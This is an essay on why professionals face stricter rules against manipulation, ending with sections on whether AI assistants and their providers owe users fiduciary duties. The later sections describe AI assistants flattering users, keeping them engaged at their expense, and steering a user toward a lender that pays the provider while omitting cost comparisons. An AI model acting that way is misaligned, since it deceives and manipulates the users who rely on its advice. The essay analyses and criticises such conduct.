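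Power also makes it easier to manipulate people without changing their beliefs. Noggle distinguishes psychological manipulation from *situational* manipulation, in which the manipulator rearranges the circumstances. In an example from the philosopher Joel Rudinow, a man named Smith wants a night in a psychiatric clinic, but the admitting officer refuses. Smith says he will climb a water tower and make such a scene that the clinic will have to take him. He does, the police talk him down, and the clinic admits him. The police have a false belief about Smith, but the officer knows what he is doing and has run out of alternatives. Smith had to climb a tower to bring this about, whereas a housing office can leave people without alternatives by moving a deadline. A rule that only forbade officials to deceive people would therefore miss much of the manipulation they are capable of.

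English judges have mostly declined to adopt power as a general explanation. In 1974 the Court of Appeal heard the case of Herbert Bundy, an elderly farmer who had mortgaged his farmhouse, his only real asset, to his bank to support his son's company. All three judges released him. Two relied on undue influence, because he had trusted the bank to advise him. Lord Denning went further and argued that inequality of bargaining power was the single idea connecting undue influence with the other cases in which courts release people from bargains. In 1985 Lord Scarman, speaking for the House of Lords in a case about another bank, doubted that the law needed such a principle and thought Parliament should decide which unequal bargains to restrict.

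His doubt is understandable, because most consumer contracts are unequal. The only petrol station for fifty miles has great power over a driver with an empty tank. The driver can fairly object if the cashier frightens him into buying things, but nobody expects the cashier to give him candid advice about the price of the sandwiches. Power explains why pressure is worse there than in a busy town, but not why anyone should have to look after the driver. Similarly, under American contract law, the school officials who came to Odorizzi's flat had to refrain from overwhelming him, but they didn't have to advise him well.

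The power explanation also fails when the client is stronger than the professional. A multinational may hire a solicitor who practises alone, know more law than she does and be able to dismiss her the next day. She still may not mislead it or hide a commission from it. Defenders of the power explanation can reply that rules have to be general, and that some do allow exceptions. The American rule on lawyers' business deals with clients, for example, exempts a lawyer who banks with a client. But the core duties of candour and loyalty allow almost no such exceptions.

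### Is a government a fiduciary?

Governments have the most power and their citizens have the least chance of leaving, which may be enough to explain why governments are held to a stricter duty. The legal scholars Evan Criddle and Evan Fox-Decent think this power also creates a duty of loyalty. John Locke described the legislature's power as fiduciary in the seventeenth century. Fox-Decent developed the idea in *Sovereignty's Promise* (2011), and he and Criddle extended it to international law in *Fiduciaries of Humanity* (2016).

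Criddle and Fox-Decent argue that a fiduciary relationship exists when one party has discretionary power over another's important interests, the other can't exercise that power herself, and the first must use it on her behalf. Private citizens may not tax one another, try one another for crimes or police the border. The state does these things for them, so in their view it is a fiduciary for everyone subject to its power, including foreigners. This doesn't require consent, just as parents hold authority for their child's benefit although the child never consented to it. Criddle and Fox-Decent conclude that a state may not dominate people or treat them as mere instruments, and they use this to explain why no treaty can make slavery or torture lawful.

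The public trust theory gives citizens stronger grounds to object to manipulation than power alone does. When the Department of Education secretly paid for newspaper columns promoting its school reform, it bypassed readers' judgement using money and authority that it held on their behalf. On this theory, that was wrong even if the reform was excellent.

A solicitor can put one client first, but a ministry serves millions of people whose interests clash. Criddle and Fox-Decent reply that the state's duty becomes one of fairness and even-handedness, like that of a trustee with several beneficiaries. Such a duty requires less loyalty to each person, but it need not weaken a rule against manipulation. A trustee who divides a fund between two sisters can't be wholly devoted to either, but he still must not trick one of them into accepting less. A government that frightens young people about their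 own risk from a disease in order to protect their grandparents seems to be tricking them in much the same way.

Ethan Leib and Stephen Galoob raise a different objection in *Fiduciary Political Theory* (2016). They treat loyalty as partly a state of mind. In their view, fiduciary norms govern how a person deliberates as well as what she does, while many rules of public law govern only conduct. A state that refrains from torture only because it fears sanctions has fully complied with the ban on torture, but a trustee who doesn't steal from the trust only because an auditor is coming has not been fully loyal. They therefore doubt that fiduciary ideas can be the foundation of such public law rules.

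The American rule on covert propaganda supports Leib and Galoob's objection, since Armstrong Williams's sincerity made no difference to the auditors. A rule that ignores motives looks more like a limit on what a powerful body may do than a duty of loyalty. This may be weak evidence, because the ban on unauthorised profits also ignores motives and everyone calls it fiduciary. Still, their objection suggests that calling governments "fiduciary" adds less to the argument from power than it first seems to. It adds the claim that officials hold their power for the people they address, which a democrat could accept without the rest of trust law.

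### Trust that other people rely on

On the third explanation, manipulation also harms people other than its victim. A mother who takes her baby for a vaccination has usually never met the nurse. She relies on nurses in general, and the arrangement works because she doesn't have to investigate this one. A nurse who exploits that reliance keeps whatever she gains, but other nurses and families share the harm if the story gets out. Professionals who weighed only their own gains and losses would therefore manipulate too often, much as fishermen who each keep their own catch will overfish a lake.

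Courts sometimes justify professional discipline by the need for public trust. In *Bolton v Law Society* (1994), Sir Thomas Bingham said that a main purpose of punishing solicitors was to preserve the reputation of a profession whose members the public can trust "to the ends of the earth". Because he thought that reputation mattered more than the fortunes of any one solicitor, a penalty could be right even if it was hard on the solicitor and he was unlikely to offend again.

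Public trust helps explain two kinds of rule that loyalty explains poorly. A patient's consent doesn't excuse a therapist who sleeps with her, partly because she can't consent on behalf of other patients, who will wonder about their own therapists. And a doctor can't justify deceiving a patient by pointing to the good it did that patient if the deception leads other people, who had no say in it, to avoid doctors.

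### Vaccination in Pakistan after the CIA's ruse

The explanation depends on the factual claim that exposed manipulation makes other people withdraw. The best evidence comes from Pakistan. In 2011 the American Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) suspected that Osama bin Laden was living in a compound in Abbottabad, and it wanted DNA from the children there as confirmation. It recruited a Pakistani doctor, Shakil Afridi, who hired health workers to give children hepatitis B vaccine. The workers didn't know about the espionage. American forces killed bin Laden in May, and on 11 July *The Guardian* reported the ruse. The Pakistani Taliban had long claimed, falsely, that vaccination was a plot to sterilise Muslims, and they could now cite a real case of vaccination being used for spying. One of their religious edicts in 2012 warned that polio workers could be spies like Afridi.

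*In Vaccines We Trust?* (Martinez-Bravo and Stegmann, 2021) used a national household survey to study 18,795 children born between January 2010 and July 2012. It counted a vaccination only if the interviewer saw it on the child's card. Most Pakistani children who get a first polio dose get it in their first three months, so parents of children born after July 2011 decided after the news was out, while most parents of children born well before then had already decided.

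Vaccination rates could have changed between the older and younger children for other reasons, so the researchers also compared districts. The drop was larger where Islamist parties had won more votes in 2008. Parents there were more likely to hear and believe the Taliban's claims. For each standard deviation of extra support for these parties, the share of children with a first polio dose fell by 5.8 percentage points, in a sample where 42% had one. Rates for measles and for the combined diphtheria, whooping cough and tetanus vaccine fell about as much. Districts near the top of the range of Islamist support lost between 23% and 39% of their vaccination rate relative to districts near the bottom.

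Several checks suggest that parents' attitudes caused this. Before the disclosure, the two kinds of district had followed similar trends. Vaccination teams visited them about as often afterwards, and the Taliban's killings of health workers began only in July 2012. Vaccination rates fell about three points more for girls than for boys, which fits the rumour that the vaccine sterilised girls. Parents in the more Islamist districts also became less likely to take a sick child to a formally trained doctor. Polio seems to have increased too, by about 0.8 cases a year per district for each standard deviation of Islamist support, roughly doubling the average. This estimate is the least certain, because it uses only four years of polio data and few districts had many cases.

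The children who missed their polio drops had no connection to the compound in Abbottabad, and nobody had deceived or pressured their parents on the CIA's behalf, so neither loyalty nor power accounts for what happened to them. But the study measures the combined effect of the CIA's ruse and the Taliban's propaganda campaign. Vaccination fell more in districts where fewer people used or trusted mainstream news, even though mainstream news had covered the ruse well, so propaganda probably caused much of the decline. Vaccination might have fallen less in a country without an organised group ready to exploit a scandal. Because the study compares districts with one another, it can't show how much vaccination fell in Pakistan as a whole.

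The damage also seems to have been partly reversible. Children born after mid-2012 did better, possibly because vaccination teams had started bringing religious leaders and edicts in favour of vaccines. In January 2013 the deans of twelve American schools of public health protested to President Obama, and the White House later announced that the CIA had promised not to use vaccination programmes as cover again.

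### The disputed effect of Tuskegee

A much longer deception began in the United States in 1932, when the Public Health Service started observing about 600 Black men in and around Macon County, Alabama, roughly 400 of whom had syphilis. The researchers let the men believe they were being treated, and withheld penicillin after it became the standard cure. To get the men to come in for diagnostic spinal taps, they sent a letter offering a "last chance for special free treatment". The press exposed the study in 1972.

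Alsan and Wanamaker (2017), in *Tuskegee and the Health of Black Men*, tried to measure how the 1972 exposure of the Tuskegee study affected men who had not taken part. They compared older Black men with other groups, before and after 1972, at different distances from the study's victims. If the news drove Black men away from doctors, especially those who lived nearer, then older Black men close to Macon County should have fared worse after 1972 than general trends among Black men or in Alabama would predict. They found that deaths and mistrust of medicine had risen in this group, and that doctor visits and hospital stays had fallen. They estimated that life expectancy at 45 fell by up to a year and a half for Black men, which would account for about 35% of the 1980 life expectancy gap between Black and white men.

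In a reanalysis titled *The Tuskegee Syphilis Experiment*, Robert Kaestner (2024) accepts that the experiment was unethical and could plausibly have made Black people distrust doctors. But he argues that the earlier paper relied on unsupported assumptions and faulty methods, and that it offers no credible evidence that the experiment caused more deaths among Black men.

The comparison by distance is open to question because newspapers all over the country carried the story, so a man in Chicago could learn of it as easily as a man in Montgomery. The comparison works only if men who lived closer felt that the story was more about them, and if nothing else was affecting older Black men in that part of the South in the same years. Both assumptions may be true, but the Pakistani study is more reliable, since it can compare children born a few months apart. The estimate of a year and a half is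 therefore too uncertain to rely on heavily in an argument about professional rules. Kaestner's criticism concerns mortality, though, and a much smaller effect on the use of doctors would still support the idea that third parties are harmed.

Both scandals were also extreme. A solicitor who hurries one client into a settlement doesn't damage trust in solicitors the way the CIA damaged trust in vaccination, and the American patients who learned that their doctors took payments from industry went on trusting them. For ordinary manipulation, the public trust explanation has to assume that many small betrayals add up, which is plausible but much harder to show.

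### Trust and secrecy

In both cases the harm to third parties came from the disclosure. If *The Guardian* had never discovered the ruse, the vaccination rate would presumably have held. So under the trust explanation, the CIA seems to have been wrong only to risk discovery, and there seems to be no objection to a manipulator who is certain to get away with it. The explanation might even be a reason to criticize the journalists for reporting the ruse.

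One reply is that no one can be certain a manipulation will stay secret. The CIA is better than most organisations at keeping secrets, and this one lasted about four months. A better reply is that trust is worth protecting only when people have good grounds for it. The philosopher Onora O'Neill argued in her 2002 Reith Lectures that we should aim to trust the trustworthy and not others, rather than simply to trust more. On her view, even an undiscovered manipulation does immediate damage, because people go on relying on something that no longer deserves their trust. But this reply bases the duty on the professional's trustworthiness, which comes from being honest and serving the people who rely on her. That is largely the loyalty explanation with candour added.

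People also withdraw trust when nobody has done anything wrong. Martinez-Bravo and Stegmann mention a study of an Indian village where vaccination rates fell after two women died in labour, apparently because families lost faith in the midwife who recommended the vaccine. If the only purpose of a rule were to keep confidence high, the midwife would have to play down the deaths.

### Six cases

Each explanation gets some cases right, and the table compares them with what existing rules and ordinary moral opinion seem to require. The rules and moral opinion differ on platforms, because the law has imposed few duties that depend on their dominance and many people think it should impose more.

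| Case | What needs explaining | Loyalty | Power | Public trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solicitor | Strict duties to clients, looser ones to opponents | Right: she undertook to serve only the client | Half right: fits a frightened client, but not a multinational, and would protect weak opponents equally | Half right: explains a ban on misleading anyone, so it fits England better than America |
| Surgeon | Must disclose material risks even if she wants only the patient's good | Half right: needs an added duty of candour | Right: the patient can't check and may be in no state to leave | Right: other patients rely on surgeons too |
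| Broker | Duties that grew with the advice brokers give, but remain lighter than an adviser's | Half right: explains why advice matters, but implies a full duty | Right: the customer can leave but can't judge the product | Wrong: many customers assume a full duty already, so trust would require one |
| Ministry | Must not hide that it is speaking; in Germany, must not campaign for a party | Wrong, unless a government is a fiduciary | Half right: citizens can't leave, but American police may still lie to suspects | Right: hidden messages make people doubt open ones |
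| Dominant platform | Few special legal duties, but wide support for more | Fits the law: the platform has undertaken nothing | Fits the critics: users can't realistically leave | Unclear: many users rely on it without trusting it |
| Trusted friend | A serious moral complaint, few legal rules, quick forgiveness | Right about the complaint | Wrong about most friends, who have little power | Wrong: strangers don't rely on this friendship |

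The friend and the platform are the hardest cases for any single explanation. A friend who manipulates you may have no power over you, yet you still feel betrayed. A platform can steer millions of people who never thought it was on their side. *Introduction and overview of chapters*, which opens a volume on online manipulation, claims that many of us feel disappointment or anger at human manipulators, while confusion, powerlessness or fatigue is typical online. This is an observation rather than an experimental finding, but it is what one would expect if the friend's wrong were disloyalty and the platform's were an abuse of power.

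The explanations also seem to support different parts of a strict rule. Loyalty best explains why more of a professional's acts count as manipulation, since clients drop their guard. Public trust better explains why good intentions are a weak excuse, since the costs fall on people the professional never considered. Unequal power is the best reason for making the influencer prove that the influence was proper, because the weaker party often lacks the records and knowledge to prove it wasn't. If that is right, different rules can rest on different explanations, and a dominant platform might reasonably have to keep records and justify its designs without owing its users the loyalty a solicitor owes clients.

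### Gibert's reductive view

All of this assumes that manipulation is a wrong in its own right, which some roles make worse. Sophie Gibert denies this in *The Wrong of Wrongful Manipulation* (2023). In her opening summary, which appears in Soziopolis' *Philosophy & Public Affairs 51 (2023), 4* (2023), she rejects the standard view that manipulating people is wrong because it spoils their practical reasoning. She holds that it is wrong only when, and because, it infringes some other right they have against interference, a position she calls the Reductive View.

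Gibert's argument relies on cases where someone makes another person's reasoning worse and seems to do nothing wrong. A saleswoman shows a customer the suits before the sweaters, so that the sweaters look cheap by comparison. A lawyer picks a charming family man as an expert witness. A basketball player taunts an opponent for playing safe until the opponent tries a foolish shot. She thinks that if worsening someone's reasoning were wrong in itself, there would be at least something to regret in these cases, but she finds nothing to regret in them.

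In *Manipulation in Work and Play*, an unpublished reply, Parmer (2024) answers that many people do find something wrong with such tactics in sales and in court. Where we accept them, as in basketball, players follow competitive conventions that serve shared goods, and those conventions can lift a ban that otherwise holds. Parmer also objects to how Gibert explains her own example, in which Molly and Sue both like Tom. Molly tells Tom, truthfully, that Sue has only ever dated tall men. Tom isn't tall, and Molly hopes he will wrongly conclude that Sue isn't interested. Gibert says this is wrong because Tom has a right not to be misled. Parmer thinks this explanation is ad hoc, because Gibert has no general theory of which rights people have, and a right not to be misled is very close to the right against manipulation that she denies.

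This objection is weaker for professionals, because their clients' rights are written down. A patient has a right to hear about material risks, and an American lawyer's client has a right to hear about settlement offers. If Gibert is correct, the strictness comes from such lists of rights, and a professional body that wants to protect people better should extend the list. A general clause forbidding "manipulation" would only be a label for breaches of the other rules. The adviser who scheduled a meeting for the anniversary of her client's bereavement would have broken no rule unless the client had some specific right, perhaps that she use what he confided only to inform his decision. Since people can usually waive their own rights, Gibert's view would also make it easier for clients to agree to pressure, unless the right protected others as well.

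### Do only the stakes differ?

A different sceptic accepts that manipulation is wrong but denies that roles have anything to do with it. *Evaluating Manipulation* (2025) gives two reasons why manipulation is wrong, and both apply to everyone. The first, which it calls Kantian, is that manipulation insults people's dignity and takes away their agency. The second, which is welfarist, is that manipulators replace the choices of people who usually know their own situation best with the choices of outsiders who know less. The sceptic could say that a single such principle applies to both the surgeon and the car dealer, and that the surgeon's rules look stricter only because more is at stake in an operation.

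Stakes in the ordinary sense can't fully explain the stricter duty. A house is the largest purchase most people ever make, but an English seller has considerable freedom in how he talks it up, while the buyer's solicitor must be scrupulous even about a £200 query over a fence. The welfarist ground partly supports a looser rule for professionals, since a surgeon knows far more than a stranger does about which treatment will work, though the patient knows better what she wants from it.

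A case from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy offers a cleaner test. Tonya has decided to leave an abusive partner but is tempted to go back, and Irving manipulates her into keeping to her decision. Most people would forgive him, though it would have been better to find another way. Suppose he does it by giving her an exaggerated warning about what happened to somebody else who went back. The danger to Tonya is the same whether Irving is her brother or her caseworker at a women's refuge, but many people would still judge the caseworker more severely.

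The sceptic can reply that more is at stake than the danger to Tonya. If the story spreads, other women may stop believing the refuge's warnings, including the accurate ones, whereas her brother's exaggeration wouldn't damage trust in the refuge. Tonya may also find it harder to check what a professional tells her than what her brother does. The reply works, but only by counting dependence and public trust among the stakes, and then the sceptic agrees with the power and trust explanations about nearly every case. The remaining question is whether the role itself matters or is only a sign that dependence and public trust are present.

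If a role is only a sign of the features that justify a stricter duty, rules should follow those features and not the job title. A neighbour who runs a widow's finances should face the solicitor's burden of proof, as he roughly does already, and a solicitor advising a multinational could have more latitude than she has now. The caseworker's rule would also have exceptions in principle. If she were sure that the exaggeration would save Tonya's life and that nobody would find out, she should use it. The best argument for a refuge forbidding it anyway is that a caseworker frightened for her client will often feel sure of both when one is false.

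## Should AI assistants and their providers be held to these duties?

An AI assistant is a good test of the idea that strict rules should be based on dependence and trust rather than job titles, because it has no job title and no professional body licenses it. The same assistant may correct a user's grammar and then advise them on whether to remortgage their house.

An AI assistant should perhaps behave as a good professional would, for example by not hurrying a user into a decision. Whether its provider, the company that trains or runs it, owes the user a duty of its own is a separate question. An assistant can behave well while its provider is in breach. Suppose an assistant gives candid advice about pensions, but its provider trains it to keep people chatting. Candour happens to serve that goal now, but nothing would keep the advice candid if that changed. Conversely, a provider with no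 conflict of interest can release an assistant that nags people.

Li (2024) proposes in *Artificial Fiduciaries* that AI systems themselves should have fiduciary responsibilities when they can make decisions as people do, as an AI member of a company board might. But software has no money to pay damages and no licence to lose. Air Canada used a similar idea in its defence after its chatbot gave a customer wrong information about bereavement fares, arguing in effect that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal called the argument "remarkable" and held the airline responsible, according to Legal 500's *Deploying Chatbots, Don’t Overlook The Legal Risks* (2026).

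Rules about motives are also harder to apply to AI assistants. Ayres and Balkin (2024), in *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions*, point out that if liability depends on intention, companies might escape it by using programs that have no intentions in the human sense. They would apply objective standards instead, and they don't hold the programs themselves responsible. Fiduciary law already works partly like this, since the court that gave Meinhard a share of Salmon's new lease didn't need to find that Salmon meant to cheat him. Wilkinson's definition of manipulation, which requires an intention, fits assistants badly, and so does the view that loyalty is partly a state of mind. But the people who choose an assistant's training goals have states of mind and can be disloyal in the ordinary way.

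### Information fiduciaries

The idea that an online company might owe its users something like a doctor's duties is older than chatbots. According to TeachPrivacy, Ian Kerr suggested it in 2001, and Daniel Solove applied it to personal data in a 2004 book. The best-known version is by the constitutional lawyer Jack Balkin, whose *Information Fiduciaries and the First Amendment* (2016) compares online services with doctors and lawyers. Professionals encourage clients to trust them with private facts, and clients can't easily check their work. Balkin thought many online services were similar because they keep their operations secret, invite trust, and leave users unable to tell what will happen to their data. He called a person or company with special duties about information obtained in this way an *information fiduciary*. He expected an online company's duties to be narrower than a doctor's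 and to depend on the kind of trust it encouraged. He also wanted to show that governments could enforce such duties without violating the right to free speech.

In December 2018 more than a dozen Democratic senators introduced a bill based on the idea. Pozen (2019) noted in *Balkanization on Balkinization* that Mark Zuckerberg, whose company was Balkin's main example, also sounded supportive.

Khan and Pozen (2019), in *A Skeptical View of Information Fiduciaries*, thought the comparison with doctors and lawyers failed. A lawyer needs her client's secrets to give him individual advice, but Facebook gives people access to a communications network and chose to make their data a condition of use. Clients also understand and approve the main terms of the relationship, whereas surveys suggested that over two-thirds of Facebook's users didn't know it collected data to classify their interests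 and traits. Khan and Pozen added that the company's directors already owed duties to shareholders, and that the constitutional benefit was probably illusory. They worried most that the fiduciary label would distract lawmakers from Facebook's business model and market dominance, which they saw as the main sources of harm.

The theory made little progress in court. During the same debate, an article on the LPE Project, a blog about law and political economy, noted that no court had yet identified an information fiduciary under the common law. It suggested that the idea was more useful as a model for legislation.

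Marks's April 2026 paper, *AI Fiduciaries and the Law*, argues that Balkin's proposal failed because it targeted the wrong companies. Social media platforms have no defined purpose to carry out for users, who don't really delegate anything to them and aren't vulnerable through trust in the way that fiduciary law requires. Companies now sell AI systems as advisers, therapists and companions, and these systems foster the features that platforms lacked. Khan and Pozen's point about expertise is therefore much weaker when applied to an assistant, which gives individual advice, than to Facebook. Their points about shareholders and the business model are as strong as before.

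### Four proposals from 2026

Lange (2026), in *AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation*, considers assistants that people use over weeks or months. The provider controls how they behave and what they remember, and can change both. Users can't inspect the training or the tests, so they can't protect themselves. They also come to rely on the provider's judgement as they confide in the assistant and adapt it to their needs. Lange accepts that control over someone's interests isn't enough for a fiduciary duty, since employers have that control too. The provider must also have undertaken to act for the user, and Lange thinks it does so by how it designs the assistant. An assistant built for advice or companionship seems attentive and on the user's side in every conversation, and so invites reliance on the company that maintains it. Lange thinks the small print can't cancel that undertaking.

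A car dealer may also promise to "look after you", but that doesn't make him a fiduciary. Lange argues that the strength of the undertaking depends on what the system is for, how much it invites people to disclose, and how long they are meant to use it. The neighbour who took over the widow's banking came to face the solicitor's burden of proof in much the same way, although he knew whom he was helping. A provider may not know a particular user, but it knows that many users will rely on a product designed to be relied on.

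Once the threshold is met, Lange thinks a provider owes four duties:

- *Loyalty.* A provider may earn a profit, but it may not let its interest in keeping people engaged shape the assistant at their expense. Training on signals that track users' benefit is fine. Satisfaction scores are a poor substitute, and relying on them becomes disloyal if the provider knows they mislead and keeps them because a correction would cost engagement. Measures tied to retention or revenue create a conflict of interest outright, which the provider must eliminate or neutralise. If it can do neither, it must stop the activity.
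- *Care.* A provider must find out what its product does to people. A user who reads one reply at a time will hardly notice a drift over several months, but the provider can see it in the combined data.
- *Candour.* An assistant shouldn't express commitments that its provider won't keep, and the provider should announce important changes beforehand. Lange cites research on a companion app whose provider changed its behaviour without telling users. The share of posts about mental health in the users' online community rose roughly fivefold. People who post in such communities are probably more attached than most users, so this doesn't show how many were hurt, but it does show that some took the change hard.
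- *Good faith.* A provider may not remake an assistant for existing users just because it has its own view of what is good for them, even if it announces the change and loses money by it. Lange compares it to a trustee who invests competently but according to her own ideology.

Erickson (2026) argues in *Who Does Your AI Work For?* that companies which design a conversational system to seem like an understanding adviser take on an adviser's responsibilities. He calls building systems to meet those responsibilities *fiduciary design*. For example, if a provider has taken money from payday lenders, its assistant should say so when a user asks about small-business loans. If the conflict of interest is serious enough, the assistant should decline to answer and explain why. The option to decline is important because the experiments on financial advice suggest that disclosure can make people feel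 more pressure to follow a biased adviser.

Marks would decide case by case, according to how the provider markets the system, how it is designed, how it presents itself in conversation and how users rely on it. He thinks AI is unlike earlier technology because the product can create the duty by what it says, so a company may end up responsible for an AI therapist it never advertised. He places systems on a spectrum, from those marketed as substitutes for a professional to those whose users credit them with an authority they never claimed. The company that offers the system to users would owe them loyalty, care and confidentiality within the role the system had in effect taken on, but not everything a doctor or lawyer owes.

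*Designing Loyalty*, a 2026 brief by Genasci Smith, Wu and King from Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence (HAI), proposes fiduciary duties for the companies behind AI agents, which carry out tasks such as booking a hotel as well as answering questions. The duties would apply to both the company that trains the underlying model and the company that operates the agent, especially where much is at stake, as in healthcare and finance. Those companies would have to disclose commercial ties that could affect the agent's choices, and couldn't steer users towards their own or their partners' products in ways that materially harmed the users. They could use a user's data only for that user's task unless the user gave informed consent to other uses. The agent would have to ask the user before taking certain high-stakes actions.

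The proposed duty applies only when an agent acts within the authority a user has delegated to it. This makes the proposal easy to administer, but leaves the same gap as Miller's theory of fiduciary power. On a strict reading, the duty doesn't cover an assistant that only recommends a hotel.

In the Stanford brief, Genasci Smith and colleagues also disagree with Marks about who should act. They expect that legislation or regulation will be necessary, because the law of agency requires the principal to directly control the agent's actions. Marks thinks courts can start now, since they have long recognised new fiduciary relationships based on the facts of each case. Both could be right, because Marks doesn't rely on the law of agency. But a user who never sees the cheaper hotel won't sue over it, and Genasci Smith and colleagues say the damages would usually be small. These are good reasons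 not to leave the matter to private lawsuits, whichever doctrine the courts use.

### One assistant, three uses

Suppose Dana, who owns a small bakery, subscribes to a general-purpose assistant. In the morning it drafts an email asking her flour supplier for more time to pay. At lunch she asks it whether to borrow $20,000, and from whom. Since her divorce, she has also been talking to it for an hour or so before bed.

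There is little reason for a special duty when the assistant only drafts Dana's email, because she reads the draft before sending it and can soften it if it is too pushy. She needs competence, honesty and some protection for what the email reveals about her finances, which a decent software company should provide anyway. Her position changes if she lets the assistant read her inbox and answer suppliers by itself, because she no longer sees what it leaves out.

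The loan is different. Her bank offers 9% a year over five years. An online lender offers 24% and pays the assistant's provider for each new customer. She would repay about $24,900 to the bank or about $34,500 to the online lender. The assistant truthfully tells her that the online lender can pay out tomorrow and doesn't need a meeting, but it doesn't compare the totals.

The loyalty explanation applies well here. Dana asked for advice about her own interests, and she has as much reason to expect loyalty as the engineer who asked a broker about her savings. The power explanation applies in part. Dana can't see how the assistant chose its facts, but she can ask somebody else, which the woman applying for housing benefit can't. Many people are in Dana's position. IBTimes UK's *MIT Professor Warns AI Can Give Financial Advice* reports a poll by Intuit Credit Karma, a personal finance company,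 in which 66% of Americans who had used generative AI had asked it for financial advice.

Public trust may matter more for assistants than for solicitors. A solicitor who takes a secret commission misleads his own clients, but one setting in a widely used assistant can mislead everyone who asks it about loans that week. Small betrayals are therefore more plausibly a cause of general distrust in the case of assistants, though this is a guess, unlike the measurement from Pakistan.

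Dana's evening conversations are most like talking with a friend, and the law mostly leaves friends alone. But friends are equally vulnerable to each other, whereas Dana's provider can change the assistant's personality overnight or discontinue it, and she can do nothing comparable to the provider. If the assistant tried to keep her talking when she needed to sleep, she would feel betrayed because she expects loyalty, and the law might get involved because the provider has more power. Public trust is a weaker reason for legal duties here, since strangers don't depend on her conversations, although they may use the same product.

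The three uses also affect one another. From the evening conversations, the assistant has learned that Dana dreads seeing her bank manager, who knows her former husband, so "You won't need a meeting" is a much stronger pitch to her. The adviser who met her client on the anniversary of his wife's death made similar use of what he had confided. Balkin's theory is most useful here, because a duty attached to the information would still apply when the assistant discussed the loan.

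The table applies each proposal's test to Dana.

| Use | Lange | Erickson | Marks | Genasci Smith and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drafting an email | Not for a one-off; yes after months of personalised use, but the duties ask for little | Hardly: she wants a text, not an adviser | Probably not, unless the provider presents it as more | Only if it also sends the email for her |
| Advising on a loan | Yes, if it is part of extended use | Yes: reveal the lender's payments, give them up or decline to answer | Probably, if it presents itself as her adviser and she relies on it | Clearly if it applies for the loan; doubtful if it only advises |
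| Daily companionship | Yes, with the most demanding duties | Yes: no prolonging conversations at her expense | Yes, if the provider designed or marketed it for this | Mostly not |

### Only a tool, with no particular role

A provider could answer that it told Dana she was using software that makes mistakes, and that a hammer's manufacturer owes nobody loyalty. Erickson replies that a hammer doesn't act as a personalised guide across every part of someone's life, and that the duty would fall on the companies, not the tool.

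That is right, but it doesn't settle how much a warning should count. Like a bank that openly sells and doesn't advise, a provider should be able to decline the duty if its product behaves accordingly. If the assistant only lists each loan with its total cost, Dana has something close to a calculator. If it says "I'd take this one, you've had enough stress this year", it is giving advice, and a sentence in the terms of service doesn't change that. For this reason, Marks would not let boilerplate cancel the duty. Lange adds that users forget a warning they read when they signed up, or assume that it doesn't apply to the present conversation. National Law Review's *When an AI Chatbot's Reassurance Becomes a Risk* takes a middle position, that a statement that the chatbot is not a doctor may matter but doesn't settle every question about how the company designed it.

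The setting also affects how much users can reasonably rely on an assistant. Mondaq's *Your Chatbot Does Not Need Authority To Create An Obligation* contrasts a chatbot that gives office hours on a public webpage with one inside a customer's account that addresses her by name. An organisation chooses where to put its chatbot, so it can't treat the customer's reliance as an accident. Some users will still treat a program as a therapist when it was offered only to correct spelling, and it seems unfair to make the provider their fiduciary for that reason alone. It would be fairer if the provider had noticed this use and developed the product around it.

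A related objection is that role-based duties cannot apply to a general-purpose assistant because it has no specific role. A surgeon's duties depend on the purpose of surgery, but nobody can say what an assistant is for. This is a serious problem for giving assistants a complete professional code, but less so for duties tied to particular functions. American pension law makes a company a fiduciary only "to the extent" that it performs certain functions, which is why Genasci Smith and colleagues use it as their model. Marks similarly limits the duty to what the system in effect took on. Lange treats fiduciary status as all or nothing but lets its demands grow with the use.

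The difficulty is noticing when the function changes. Dana may begin by asking for help with the wording of an email and end up asking whether her business will survive. A human accountant would notice that Dana now wanted advice, and might say that they needed to see the books first. An assistant should do at least as much. A provider that sells the ability to follow a conversation can't plead that it couldn't tell when the topic had changed.

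### Whom else the provider serves

Khan and Pozen thought that directors couldn't put users first without failing shareholders. Tuch (2020), in *A General Defense of Information Fiduciaries*, answers that this misreads Delaware law, which they had relied on. Delaware directors must pursue profit within the law, and can be liable for deliberately having the company break its legal obligations, even if the breach was profitable. If the law gave users a fiduciary claim, directors would have to respect it. Tuch adds that financial firms have long had duties of this kind, and that a company's strong self-interest is a reason to impose the duty rather than an obstacle to it.

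This largely resolves the legal conflict but not the economic one. If advertisers are a company's only paying customers, its directors will interpret a duty to users as narrowly as their lawyers allow. A subscription helps because it makes Dana a paying customer, but the provider still profits from making her reluctant to leave.

Duties to users are harder to assign when the AI provider's customer is a business. The assistant on a bank's website may run on a model trained by another company, which the bank pays. ZwillGen's *The Fiduciary in the Machine* (2026), a law firm essay, says that developers currently owe duties to their shareholders and perhaps to the firms that deploy their models, but not to the end user. *Agents Aren't Agents*, a draft conference paper, describes control over AI agents as split among developers, hosts and providers, which divides loyalties before a user is even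 involved.

Lange argues that the duties should follow control. A company that sets the training goals owes users loyalty in choosing them, while a company that monitors conversations or changes the assistant's behaviour owes them care and good faith in doing so. This is sensible, but it doesn't settle whether the bank's assistant may promote the bank's own loans. The rules for American lawyers suggest part of an answer. A bank could pay for an assistant without interfering in its advice, as a relative may pay for a client's lawyer, or it could run one that openly sells for the bank. It shouldn't present an assistant that sells for the bank as one that gives independent advice. The company that trained the model would owe Dana less, but it shouldn't secretly build in a preference for anybody's products.

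### Flattery and obedience

A duty of loyalty that meant pleasing the user would make assistants worse. Sen's *When AI chatbots become advisors, who is responsible when things go wrong?* describes a March 2026 study in *Science*, which found that 11 AI models endorsed users' positions 49% more often than humans did. In experiments with 2,405 participants, flattering replies could leave people more convinced that they were right and less willing to take responsibility or repair a quarrel. The humans' judgements weren't necessarily correct, but the effect on participants is a reason for concern either way. A separate study in *Nature* found that five models trained to sound warmer did worse on medical knowledge and were more likely to endorse false beliefs.

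Professional loyalty does not require agreeing with the client, however. On Laby's account, a fiduciary adopts the client's goals, and these may conflict with what the client wants to hear at the moment. Erickson says a loyal assistant would admit uncertainty and gently challenge a user's impulses. Lange thinks flattery breaches the duties of loyalty and candour, because the provider is disloyal if it trains the system for engagement at users' expense, and the flattering reply itself is not candid.

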